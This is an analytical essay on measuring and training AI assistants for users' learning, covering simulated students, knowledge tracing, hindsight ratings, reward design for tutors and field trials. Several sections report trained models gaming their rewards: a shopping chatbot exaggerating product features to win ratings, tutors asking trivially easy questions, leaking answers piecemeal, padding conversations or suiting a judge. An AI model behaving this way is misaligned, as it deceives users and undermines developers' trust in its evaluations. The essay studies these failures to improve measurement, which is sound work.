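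In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) report similar observations from interviews with 12 experienced teachers who had tutored students played by GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now very old. The teachers found the simulated students too attentive and too quick to agree, and noticed that their knowledge sometimes jumped instead of building up. One teacher remarked that none of them ever said, "Forget it. I can't do it." The simulated students wrote 68% of the words in their conversations, compared with 12–34% for students in records of real teaching. Yet teachers in the original project had rated 79% of the conversations as typical of a sixth-grader, so a simulated student can seem realistic and still differ from real students in important ways.

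Role-play tends to produce one generic student, so *HACHIMI-II* (2026) has the model predict what a particular learner will do. This uses the model's knowledge instead of suppressing it, because predicting that someone will wrongly average two speeds requires knowing both the correct method and where this learner departs from it. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) instead tries to remove the knowledge from the model.

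KnowSim records how well the user knows each concept, but not what they wrongly believe about it, and leaves Gemini to invent the mistakes. So a clear explanation of borrowing would help any KnowSim user who was struggling with subtraction, whatever their confusion was. Yuan and colleagues propose a five-level scale for describing simulated learners, from E0, where nobody has specified what the learner knows, to E4, where the learner's knowledge and how it changes are fitted to data from real people. KnowSim comes closest to E2, which tracks progress without modelling particular misconceptions.

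Checking the response to help requires an estimate of what real learners know as they go along. *Knowledge tracing* provides one. The classic version, which dates from 1994, keeps a probability that the learner has mastered each skill and updates it after every answer. Suppose the probability is 0.4, someone who has mastered the skill answers correctly 90% of the time, and someone who hasn't guesses correctly 20% of the time. After a correct answer it becomes

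(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.75

If learners who haven't mastered the skill have a 15% chance of learning it from each attempt, the estimate rises again to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 0.79. The method is Bayes' rule, adjusted for learning. Adak and colleagues describe newer versions that use what a student says in conversation as evidence of mastery, which is harder than marking a list of answers.

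KnowSim generates a simulated user's behaviour from what that user knows, the reverse of knowledge tracing, which infers knowledge from behaviour. Researchers could combine them by tracing real learners and adjusting KnowSim's rules until its simulated users learned at the same pace. Scarlatos and colleagues did part of this. They estimated how much each student's mastery changed after a real message and after a simulated one, and scored the similarity of the two changes from 0 to 1. The small trained models scored about 0.88, and GPT-4.1 with simple prompting scored 0.81.

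Ranking assistants is the easiest of the three, because errors that affect every assistant equally cancel out. Dou and colleagues collected 909 conversations in which people worked with one of nine models on a mathematics problem or a document. GPT-4o then played each user, and a language model rated the assistant. With a basic prompt, the rank correlation between these ratings and people's ratings was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the user raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

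That is good enough to be useful, with two reservations. The profiles came from the same conversations whose ratings the simulator was trying to match, so they may have contained hints about how those conversations went. And on writing tasks, people rated all but the two weakest models about equally, so a simulator could do fairly well just by identifying those two.

For mathematics, the best profile described only how the person interacted, such as how long their messages were and how often they asked for clarification. Adding what the person knew didn't help. This makes sense if the aim is to predict ratings, but a simulator that does that well could still be useless for predicting learning, since ratings and learning tended to move in opposite directions in KnowChat.

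### When similar models teach, learn and grade

In KnowSim, a GPT model builds the graph of concepts, Gemini plays the user and judges the explanations, and Claude rates the conversation. The assistants being compared are also mostly GPT, Gemini and Claude models. This circularity could distort the results in several ways.

The simplest risk is that a model might give higher marks to text that resembles its own. Lee and colleagues checked for this when they chose Claude as the rater, and Claude gave its highest average rating to a Gemini model. Dou and colleagues likewise found no sign that GPT-4o overrated its own replies. But in KnowSim, Gemini's judgement of whether a concept was well explained matters more, because it determines the gain, and the check on the rater doesn't cover that judgement.

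Shared mistakes are harder to detect. If an assistant says that a positive test means a 1% chance of disease, and the model grading it makes the same error, the evaluation will record that the user learned something. KnowSim's reference answers should catch many errors of this kind, but they help less with judging clarity. The grader has to decide whether a reply could teach a concept to someone who doesn't already understand it. Because the grader does understand the concept, it may fill in a skipped step and rate the explanation as complete.

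KnowSim's rules can also make the scores misleading. If real people learn more by struggling with a problem than the rules allow, every assistant that makes users struggle will score too low. Rerunning the comparison with a different model as the user and grader would show how much the ranking depends on Gemini, but only tests of real learners can show whether the rules are right.

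## Training models on users' outcomes

When developers use a simulator to compare finished assistants, its errors may lead them to rank a worse assistant above a better one. Training an assistant on the same simulator is riskier because the assistant learns to produce whatever the simulator overrates, an example of Goodhart's law.

### Asking for the rating after the outcome

The smallest change to training on users' ratings is to collect the ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this with shopping advice in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation). Their chatbot could see the price and eight features of each of three products. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played a customer who had to ask the chatbot for this information. The customer bought one product or none, found out how the choice had turned out, and only then judged the chatbot. For comparison, Liang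 and colleagues trained another version on judgements the customer made before finding out.

They also scored each decision separately, to check whether the advice had helped:

- A customer who buys nothing scores 0.
- A customer who buys something unsuitable scores −1.
- Anyone else scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid.

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution. Television A costs $1,000 and doesn't have it, while B at $1,500 and C at $1,850 both do. Buying B scores 1,500/1,500 = 1, buying C scores 1,500/1,850 ≈ 0.81, and buying A scores −1. Now suppose the product details don't say whether A has 8K, and the chance that it does is p. Buying A then scores 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so its expected score is 2p − 1, which is positive only if p is above a half. If p is 0.3 and a chatbot promises that A has 8K, a customer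 who buys it leaves happy but has an expected score of −0.4.

An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, so the chatbot can raise the rating by exaggerating. A hindsight rating depends on a simulated outcome, which is based on the product's real features rather than the chatbot's claims. A false claim can still persuade the customer to buy product A, but the customer then finds that it lacks 8K and gives a low rating. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't influence them, so training doesn't reward it for raising false hopes.

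| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulated customers (Llama 2 7B chatbot)** | | |
| Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | 0.97 | 0.41 |
| Utility | −0.71 | 0.18 |
| **Real people (Llama 3 8B chatbot)** | | |
| Rating before learning the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
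| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something unsuitable, because only an unsuitable purchase can make the score negative. The 200 people in the human study made imaginary purchases and chose from a short list of questions with prepared answers. They rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have seen little difference.

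Both chatbots were small and are now out of date, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a current assistant would exaggerate, but the argument for hindsight doesn't depend on the size of the model. The simulated outcomes didn't have to be very accurate either. When Liang and colleagues had the small Llama 2 model predict them instead, utility was still positive, at 0.12. However, it is easier to predict whether a television will have 8K than whether a job will suit someone.

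A chatbot can still exploit facts the customer never learns. In the human study, buyers learned only whether the product met their requirement, and non-buyers learned nothing. Ratings collected this way wouldn't penalise a chatbot for recommending C over B, or for wrongly saying that no television had 8K.

Some consequences also take longer to appear. Liang and colleagues work out how much a rating can miss if it comes after N periods. If each period counts γ times as much as the one before, and R is the difference between the best and worst value a period can have, a comparison of two choices can be wrong by at most

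γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the two choices can differ by up to 10. The error could be as large as 3.1 after 10 simulated periods, but at most about 0.4 after 30. So hindsight would help the patient who needs treatment in six months only if the simulation covered at least those six months.

### Rewarding the learner's next answer

In tutoring, the natural outcome to reward is a correct answer from the student. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, scored each possible tutor reply as

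score = λ × predicted chance that the student's next answer is correct + (1 − λ) × teaching quality

Scarlatos and colleagues scored each tutoring reply by giving equal weight (λ = 0.5) to its teaching quality and the predicted chance that the student would answer correctly next. A model that estimates the student's knowledge from the conversation made the prediction. GPT-4o judged teaching quality, including whether the reply identified the mistake and avoided giving away the final answer. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies whenever the scores differed by more than 0.1.

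The predicted chance of a correct answer rose to 0.65 with the trained tutor, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors in the original conversations. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's teaching almost the same as its own.

The tutor mostly achieved this by asking easier questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen, and the student has forgotten to subtract the cost. GPT-4o worked out the profit on a half dozen and asked the student to recalculate the total, which had a predicted 0.59 chance of a correct answer. The trained tutor asked what $50 divided by 2 is, which had a predicted chance of 0.84. Both replies got 10 out of 10 for teaching, so their scores would differ by 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.59) = 0.125, which is enough to teach a model to prefer the easier question.

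Breaking a problem into small steps is often good teaching, and GPT-4o's reply did more of the student's work. But the tutor chooses the question that determines its reward, so if nothing stops it, it can ask questions the student could have answered without help and still appear to have taught them something. The teaching-quality score is meant to prevent this, but Scarlatos and colleagues found that the trained tutor sometimes asked only for simple arithmetic.

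The prediction is also hard to check. Two university students ranked replies by how likely each was to lead to a correct answer, and their rankings barely agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.06) or with the model's (0.08 on average). On average, though, they ranked the trained tutor's replies highest. GPT-3.5 played the students in the conversations used for training and testing, so no real students were tutored.

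### Answer leakage

Rewarding success at the end of a conversation prevents the tutor from scoring well just by asking one easy question, but it creates an incentive to give away the answer. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, measured this trade-off. A small tutor, Qwen 2.5 7B, discussed a mathematics problem with a student played by Llama 3.1 8B. Afterwards the student model tried the problem several times with the conversation still in view. Judge models also checked whether the tutor had leaked the answer or been unhelpful, and the reward was

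reward = share of attempts that were correct − λ if any judge objected

Suppose a tutor that states the answer gets the student to 100% and one that gives hints gets the student to 60%. With a penalty of λ for stating the answer, the first tutor's reward is 1 − λ and the second's is 0.6, so stating the answer gets the higher reward whenever λ is below 0.4.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate, in points | Conversations with a leaked solution |
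|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, the tutor gave away the solution in nine conversations out of ten. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leaks and reduced the rise in solve rate by only about five points, so this tutor could often get the student to the answer without stating it. Raising the penalty from 1 to 1.25 improved both the leak rate and the solve rate, which suggests that results vary by several points between training runs by chance.

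When the penalty was low, some tutors leaked the answer in pieces, for example by reducing the last step to "2 + 3 = ?". A judge that looks only for a stated answer could miss this. Adak and colleagues distinguish leaks like these, which come from the pressure to be helpful, from leaks that a student extracts by demanding the answer. The simulated student had no reason to demand the answer, so the experiment provides little evidence of how the tutor would respond to a student who did.

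Testing the student on a new problem would make leaking the answer much less useful, just as "nine per cent" didn't help someone who had to work out the chance of a second disease. But if every new problem used the same method, the tutor's best strategy might be to drill that method without explaining when it applies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a delayed test of transfer would measure learning more precisely, but they didn't train on one.

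*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards the quality of the whole conversation instead. Its simulated students, like KnowSim's, have a record of which concepts they know. A judge model scores the tutor on eight qualities, including accuracy, avoiding leaks, asking good questions and giving emotional support. If the tutoring ends before it is complete, the tutor scores zero on all eight, so it can't score well by being pleasant to a student who then gives up.

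If the eight scores were averaged directly, the one that varied most between conversations would have the most influence. Chang and colleagues therefore measure how far each score is above or below those of other conversations about the same problem, in standard deviations, and average the results. These conversations all start with an identical simulated student, so the tutor doesn't get credit for an easy learner. If developers instead rewarded raw scores from real users, an assistant could look better just because weaker learners stopped using it.

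Training raised the tutor's score for avoiding leaks from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, as graded by a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In an early version, conversations also grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7, presumably because longer conversations gave the tutor more chances to do what training rewarded. A penalty for extra rounds brought the length down to 6.9 rounds in the final version without lowering its average score.

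The main way the tutor can still game its reward is by suiting the judge's preferences. In blind comparisons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model. But they preferred GPT-5.1 to the trained tutor, even though Gemini had given GPT-5.1 only 51.6 for avoiding leaks. Teachers may give less weight to leaks than the reward does. Neither the teachers' preferences nor the judges' scores show which tutor's students would have learned more.

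### Which reply deserves the credit

A reward given at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies helped. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues gave every tutor reply in a conversation the same credit. If a student solves the problem after the tutor asks one excellent question and makes five useless remarks, training reinforces all six replies.

Useless remarks turn up about as often in failures as in successes, so the credit and blame they receive eventually even out, but this can take a long time. Suppose one good question raises a student's chance of success from 50% to 55%. A researcher would need about 800 conversations with the question and 800 without it to distinguish that effect from chance. That many conversations would be easy to generate with a simulator but hard to collect in a school.

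Scoring each reply separately, as Scarlatos and colleagues did, avoids the wait for delayed outcomes. According to Adak and colleagues, immediate scores are easier for a tutor to learn from but also easier to game, while delayed outcomes reflect students' learning more closely but are noisier.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, tried a compromise for general assistants. A simulated user continues the conversation for a few turns after each possible reply, and the reply's reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

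reward for a reply = average of (task success − penalty for length + interactivity)

A model rates interactivity, or how well the assistant engages the user. Suppose a tutor could either ask to see a student's working or explain the method, and the simulator continues the conversation four times from each reply. If the student succeeds three times after the question and once after the explanation, the average task success is 0.75 and 0.25 respectively. The conversation before the reply was the same, so apart from chance, the difference is due to the reply.

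In one example, a user wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply provides the code immediately but guesses that the user wants common words and capitals removed. The other asks about such choices first. A judge that sees only the reply rates the code higher. A judge that looks two or three turns ahead rates the question much higher, because the user's answers lead to code that works and the guesses don't.

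Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way and had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants. The trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the original model. This is good evidence that looking ahead can improve both task success and ratings, but the researchers did not test what the writers had learned.

Rewarding interactivity also encourages the assistant to ask unnecessary questions. On a separate set of questions, the trained assistant asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% for the original model, but also on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

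Wu and colleagues' method could reward learning if the simulated learner took a test at the end of each conversation. The accuracy of that reward would depend on whether the simulated learner responded to teaching as a real one would.

### StudentSim and the chess tutor

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of real learners instead of asking a general model to act as a student. They first trained one model on the records of many people, then adjusted a copy for each person. For chess, they trained the first model on 100,000 records from 100 players, then adjusted copies for 30 other players using 1,000 records each.

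They measured *behavioural fidelity*, which is how closely the simulator matches what the student did on problems the simulator hasn't seen. In chess, this is the share of positions in which the simulator chooses the move the player made. They also measured *guidance responsiveness*, which is how often the simulator switches to the answer a tutor was steering towards after it is shown a student's wrong answer and the tutor's explanation.

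| Chess simulator | Behavioural fidelity | Guidance responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4, told about the player | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, a model that predicts human moves | 0.45 | 0.27 |

A fidelity of 0.51 is impressive because players often have several reasonable moves. The lead over GPT-5.4 was much smaller in mathematics (0.64 to 0.61).

The figure for responsiveness is harder to interpret. A language model wrote the chess guidance after the games, so the real players never saw it, and nobody knows how many of them would have followed it. A score of 1 would mean a student who always follows the guidance, which no real student does. Do and colleagues found that simulated students often corrected themselves whatever feedback they got. A simulator with that fault could still score well, because the measure includes no useless guidance. Yang and colleagues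 want a responsive simulator because a tutor can't learn from a student who never changes, but a tutor that trains on a student who is too easy to teach may never learn what to do when an explanation fails.

They then used the simulator to train a chess tutor. Given a position and a real player's bad move, the tutor wrote guidance, and the simulator then chose a new move. The reward depended on how much better the new move was than the original, according to the chess engine Stockfish. The simulator was trained on many players and not adjusted for any individual. Competitive players compared this tutor with one trained using GPT-5.4 as the student and with one that had no such training.

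| Chess tutor | Replies without a misleading error | Guidance, out of 5 | Personalisation, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
| StudentSim as the student | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor trained on StudentSim did best on all three ratings, but its reward also penalised wrong descriptions of the board and favoured the intended teaching style, which the GPT-5.4 version's reward did not. These two additions probably account for much of its lead in accuracy and personalisation, because they reward similar qualities. Yang and colleagues reply that both additions need access to the simulator's internal workings, which aren't available for a closed model like GPT-5.4. That is a practical advantage of a small open model, but it doesn't show that a more realistic student produced the better tutor. The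 fairest comparison is the guidance rating, where the StudentSim tutor led the GPT-5.4 version by only 0.23 points, based on 74 ratings by eight people.

The players judged the guidance, but nobody tested whether it improved anyone's chess. The reward also has the same weakness as the one for mathematics tutors, because the easiest way to get the student to play the best move is to name it. Only the reward for teaching style discourages this. A player who is told the move may make the same mistake in the next game.

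### Choosing practice problems for real students

The evidence closest to real learning comes from the five-month trial mentioned earlier. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which was part of a Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which was designed to avoid giving away answers. For half the students, reinforcement learning chose the difficulty of the next practice problem from four levels, while the others worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. Reinforcement learning didn't change how the chatbot replied.

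The algorithm describes each student with three numbers: how well they perform at the start of a topic, how well they could eventually perform, and how fast they improve. It assigns probabilities to many possible combinations of these numbers and, as in knowledge tracing, updates them with evidence such as how many attempts the student needed to solve a problem.

Beginners rarely write a working program on the first try, often because of a missing bracket or a typing error, so recording only whether the first attempt was right would have been nearly useless. A language model therefore estimated how many attempts were serious and whether the student was asking the chatbot for explanations or just for answers. The algorithm then simulated many possible sequences of problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, assigned its first problem, and planned again after the student solved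 it.

At the end, students took a written exam in person without devices. Those with personalised practice scored 0.15 SD higher, enough to move a student from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.28 SD, so the benefit could be very small. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students with some experience gained almost nothing. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who took part. It excludes those who dropped out or were flagged for cheating, among others, though similar shares of both groups dropped out.

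Chung and colleagues say that, by some estimates, the gain is equivalent to six to nine months of schooling. That comparison is generous because the estimates are based on yearly progress in general schooling, while the exam covered a single course.

The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the students with personalised practice asked the chatbot better questions. Differences in time spent and number of attempts could statistically account for the whole gain, but engagement wasn't randomly assigned, so this doesn't prove that engagement caused it. The students with personalised practice also got harder problems on average. Chung and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, but their evidence is a pilot analysis of only 28 students, too few to rule out that explanation.

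The algorithm could have exploited its own estimate of mastery. For example, if solving easy problems raised the estimate too quickly, the algorithm would have assigned more of them and recorded rapid progress. Chung and colleagues limited this by requiring every student to solve at least two problems at each of the three harder levels in every topic. More importantly, the exam was separate from the reward and marked by outside graders, so inflated estimates alone wouldn't have raised exam scores. Students may still have learned mainly what the exam covered, since nobody tested them later or on a different kind of programming task.

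Even in this trial, the exam was used only to evaluate the algorithm, not to train it. Training directly on exam results would have been very difficult because the algorithm made around 150 choices for each student, across ten topics with usually 15 problems each, and the exam would have provided a single score for all of those choices five months later.

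## Which measures can run at scale

In Taipei, one exam was enough to compare two ways of choosing practice problems. But a developer that changes its assistant every few weeks needs many such comparisons, and the differences are usually small.

### The price of a small difference

Researchers often plan a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With two equal groups, this requires

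people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect size. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Because the formula squares d, detecting half the difference takes four times as many people.

Detecting a difference of 0.3 SD takes about 174 people per group, and detecting 0.1 SD takes 1,568. If each person takes part for an hour and earns $20, comparing two versions costs about $7,000 for the larger difference and $63,000 for the smaller. The Khan Academy programme in Tennessee raised scores by 0.06 SD over a school year. Detecting an effect that small would take about 4,360 people per group and cost about $174,000 at the same rate.

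The rate of $20 an hour is realistic. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026) paid students $50 for a session of up to 154 minutes in *StudentBench*. They invited about 70,000 students and analysed results from 2,383. Each student took a 27-question test modelled on the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school. The students then spent an hour working with one of 13 AI tutors, working with a human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second test alone.

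Students with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or between one and two extra correct answers. Human tutors did about as well as the AI tutors. Ranking the AI tutors against each other was much harder. Most had around 160 sessions across the two halves of the exam, and gains had a standard deviation of about 16 points. Two tutors would therefore have to differ by about 5 points, most of the tutors' advantage over videos, for the study to detect the difference reliably. Six AI tutors individually passed a test of equivalence with human tutors, but the test allowed a difference of up to 4 points either way.

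Many trials are far smaller. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) lists one with 77 dental students, which by the same formula could reliably detect only differences of 0.64 SD or more. It also describes a trial in Sierra Leone that analysed 1,423 pupils but randomised 48 whole classrooms. Pupils in the same class tend to have similar scores, so each adds less information than a pupil picked at random. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, the 1,423 pupils provide about as much information as 365 independent ones, and the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect rises from 0.15 to 0.29 SD.

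Developers can reduce the number of people they need by adjusting for scores on the first test. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with scores on the second, the adjustment roughly halves the number (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). Having each person use both versions can help too, as long as what they learn from one doesn't carry over to the other.

A large company could reasonably spend $63,000 on a release test, but scoring every training response this way would be much less practical. InstructGPT's last training stage used about 31,000 prompts, and an hour-long test for one response to each would have cost $620,000. A large developer could afford that, but each score would be a very poor measure of the response, because the result depends so much on the individual learner. Training would also have to pause before every update while people finished their tests.

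### The proxies compared

The costs below are rough estimates that assume $20 an hour for people's time and leave out recruitment and the cost of running the assistant. The assistant's cost can matter, since in StudentBench it ranged from 7 cents a session for the cheapest model to $21 for the most expensive.

| Measure | Cost per observation | Delay | Topics covered | Noise | Ease of gaming | Best use |
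|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User rating | Almost nothing | Seconds | Nearly all | High for one rating, low for a large average | High, through flattery or confident errors | Training, alongside other measures |
| Task success, model alone | Cents | Minutes | Work a program can check | Low | Moderate, through gaps in the tests | Training and release tests |
| Task success, people with the assistant | $10–20 | About an hour | Work with a clear standard | Moderate | Moderate, by doing all the work | Release tests |
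| Model's grade for a chat | Cents | Minutes | Nearly all | Low, but bias may be large | High, by suiting the grader | Screening and monitoring |
| Simulated user's gain | About 10 cents | Minutes | Topics with a reference answer | Low, but bias may be large | High, by exploiting the simulator | Training and screening |
| Downstream user accuracy | $3–10 | Minutes to days | Questions with a known answer | Moderate | Moderate, by supplying answers without understanding | Release tests |
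| Learning gain | $20–50 | One to three hours | Subjects with good tests | High | Low if the problems are new | Release tests |
| Retention and transfer | $40–100 | Weeks or months | Subjects with good tests | High, and people drop out | Lowest | Periodic audits |

The measures that are practical to use in training are mostly the easiest to game. They score what the assistant writes, which is available immediately, but training can change the writing to raise the score without improving what users understand. The main exception is work that a program can check.

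Besides adding expense, delay can make results outdated. Northcutt and colleagues collected their data over two months in the summer of 2026, and by the time they published in September, OpenAI and Anthropic had released stronger models than any in the study. A test of retention after six months would often evaluate an assistant that few people still used.

### OpenAI's measurement suite

In March 2026, OpenAI announced the Learning Outcomes Measurement Suite, an attempt to measure learning inside a widely used assistant, along with early results from its study-mode trial. OpenAI is working on the suite with the University of Tartu in Estonia and a Stanford research group.

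OpenAI first removes identifying details from conversations. The suite's classifier models then search them for "learning moments" and label features such as engagement and the correction of errors. Graders score each moment on whether the learner achieved their aim and whether the assistant taught well. Other graders check for changes in each learner over time, in qualities such as persistence and planning. Learners also take standard tests of critical thinking, creativity and memory through ChatGPT before, during and after they have access to the assistant. Schools can add exam scores, attendance and classroom observations.

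Only the tests and exams measure learning directly, and only if students take them without help. The classifiers and graders estimate it from chats, which leave out much of the evidence. A student who closes the window and works through a problem on paper may look less persistent than one who keeps asking for hints. The suite also tracks recall of earlier conversations, which would be direct evidence of retention if students answered from memory, but students at home can look back at the earlier chat.

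A term of good algebra teaching may not change a student's score on a standard test of general critical thinking, so an unchanged score wouldn't mean the student had learned nothing. Exam scores more closely reflect what the student studied, but they depend on teachers, parents and revision as well as on the assistant.

OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) uses chat logs to study learning behavior at a scale no survey could match. It found up to 70 million conversations a week in which people used ChatGPT to test themselves. Of these, 58% included the learner's own attempt and 36% included a check for misconceptions. But the company describes these as patterns of use, not learning outcomes, and in its broader analysis of homework it can't yet distinguish productive practice from hunting for quick answers.

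### The study in Estonia

The suite's main test is in Estonia, where the national programme AI Leap gives upper secondary students a version of ChatGPT that tends to ask questions before it helps. Students gained access in late January 2026. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the developers continually test the app against 19 criteria from educational psychologists, such as whether it asks students to explain their reasoning. A randomised trial combines the students' chat logs with standardised tests.

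OpenAI said at the launch that nearly 20,000 students would take part. According to August slides from TI-Hüpe (2026), the foundation that runs the programme, about 20,000 students had access and more than 9,000 were in the research study. Of the 19,674 students invited, 12,417 had opened an account by May, and 5,705 used it in a month.

There are no published results on learning yet. OpenAI's August report says outcomes "have not yet been established", and TI-Hüpe plans interim results for the 2026/27 school year and results on impact for 2027/28. These results may be hard to interpret. Between 64% and 90% of Estonian students were already using commercial AI tools, so a control group without the app would still include many students who use AI.

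In spring 2026, 182 students answered a survey about the app, and their average satisfaction was 3.07 against a target of 4.2. The main complaint was that the app asks too many questions, and some students said ordinary ChatGPT was better. Others praised the app for not giving answers away. A developer that had only these ratings would probably make the app ask fewer questions. That could be the right change if the questions are tedious, but it could also remove the part that teaches. The trial should help to settle this, but its results will come about two years after the app reached students.

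OpenAI's *A consequential moment for AI and education* acknowledges the problem of speed and introduces the Learning Lab, a research network that will look for "rapid proof points" alongside long-term causal studies.

### Short quizzes inside a product

A quicker option is to ask users a question or two inside the assistant. Someone who asked about a positive medical test might get a new problem about a different disease the next day, with a minute to answer it. If the developer randomly assigned users to versions of the assistant, it could compare the share of correct answers for each version.

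Asking each person one question gives a very noisy measure, but a popular assistant has enough users to make up for it. If about half of people answer correctly, a difference of 3 percentage points between versions is 0.06 standard deviations, and the developer needs about 4,360 answers per version to detect it. If 2% of users respond, the developer has to invite 218,000 people per version. That interrupts a lot of people, but they are a small share of users if the assistant has hundreds of millions.

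A larger problem is that the users who answer the quiz may not be representative. Suppose half of an assistant's users are keen and gain 0.4 on average, while the rest gain 0.1. Two versions of the assistant teach them equally well. With the first version, 4% of each group answer the quiz, and the average gain among them is 0.25. The second version asks more questions, which irritates the less keen users, so only 1% of them answer, while the keen users still answer at 4%. The average rises to (4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.1)/5 = 0.34, and the second version appears to teach better because fewer of the users who gain least took the quiz.

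Randomly assigning people to versions doesn't prevent this, because the version affects who responds. The developer can compare response rates between versions and pay a random subset of non-responders to take the test. But even with $50 on offer, StudentBench's final analysis covered only about 3% of the students invited.

People can also look up the answers to a quiz. Northcutt and colleagues recorded each time a student left the test page and excluded anyone who did so more than ten times, but still couldn't rule out outside help. Monitoring someone this closely would be hard to justify when they had only asked about a headache. Taking a quiz may also teach people something. This needn't bias a comparison between two versions of an assistant if both groups of users take the same quiz, but the measured gains may not apply to users who aren't quizzed.

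Quizzes fit most naturally into products where people expect to answer questions, such as Eedi, a mathematics platform that hundreds of British secondary schools use in lessons. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) report a trial on the platform that randomly assigned students to written hints or a live tutoring chat. Every student and tutor gave informed consent. An adult who wants a recipe converted to grams has much less reason to accept a quiz.

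Consent matters more for the quiz than for a thumbs-up, because the quiz reveals what a person doesn't know and the developer has to link it to what they asked. A record that someone misunderstood their HIV test result is more sensitive than a star rating. Removing names helps, but months of conversations may still identify someone. The developer should ask permission separately for the quiz, for linking it to the chat and for using either in training, and should not penalize users who refuse.

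The law may largely decide which measures can run at scale with children. Estonia had to amend its legislation in December 2025 before schools could use AI apps in formal teaching. Its AI Leap programme also required that students' conversations not be used to train the underlying model. This protects students, but it makes some of the chats with the best evidence of learning unavailable as training data. In TI-Hüpe's *AI Leap Risk Assessment*, ethicists at the University of Tartu list data breaches among the programme's main risks and warn that schools may have too little control to meet their own legal duties.

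### When a cheap measure can replace an expensive one

A *surrogate* is an early or cheap measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. Medicine has long experience with them, because waiting to see whether patients die is slow. In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for relying on one. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. The demanding condition is that the surrogate captures the treatment's whole effect:

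P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

For an assistant, the treatment is the version, the outcome might be a learner's score on a test a month later, and the surrogate might be the number of practice problems the learner gets right today. The condition requires two learners with the same number right today to have the same expected test score, whichever version they used. It fails if one version gave bigger hints.

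Even if a surrogate measure correlates strongly with an outcome, improving the surrogate may not improve the outcome. Doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and they had drugs that suppressed those heartbeats. But in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in the 1980s, patients who took one of two such drugs died more often than patients who took a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats but harmed patients in another way.

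A mastery rule in the mathematics software NUMI made pupils complete several more questions, but they did no better a week later. The number of questions completed may therefore be a poor measure of learning when the software forces pupils to continue, even if it tracks learning when they choose how much to practise.

StudentBench shows how hard it is to find a good surrogate for learning gains in tutoring. Expert tutors made 2,028 comparisons of the AI tutors' lesson plans and practice problems. Their preferences clearly separated most pairs of models, which the learning gains could not do. But some models that ranked poorly still taught about as well as human tutors, so a clear ranking doesn't show that the preferences predict learning. Students' accuracy on practice problems was a more promising surrogate in the mathematics sessions, where students who got more problems right also gained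 more. The verbal sessions showed no significant link, so a surrogate that works in one subject may not work in another.

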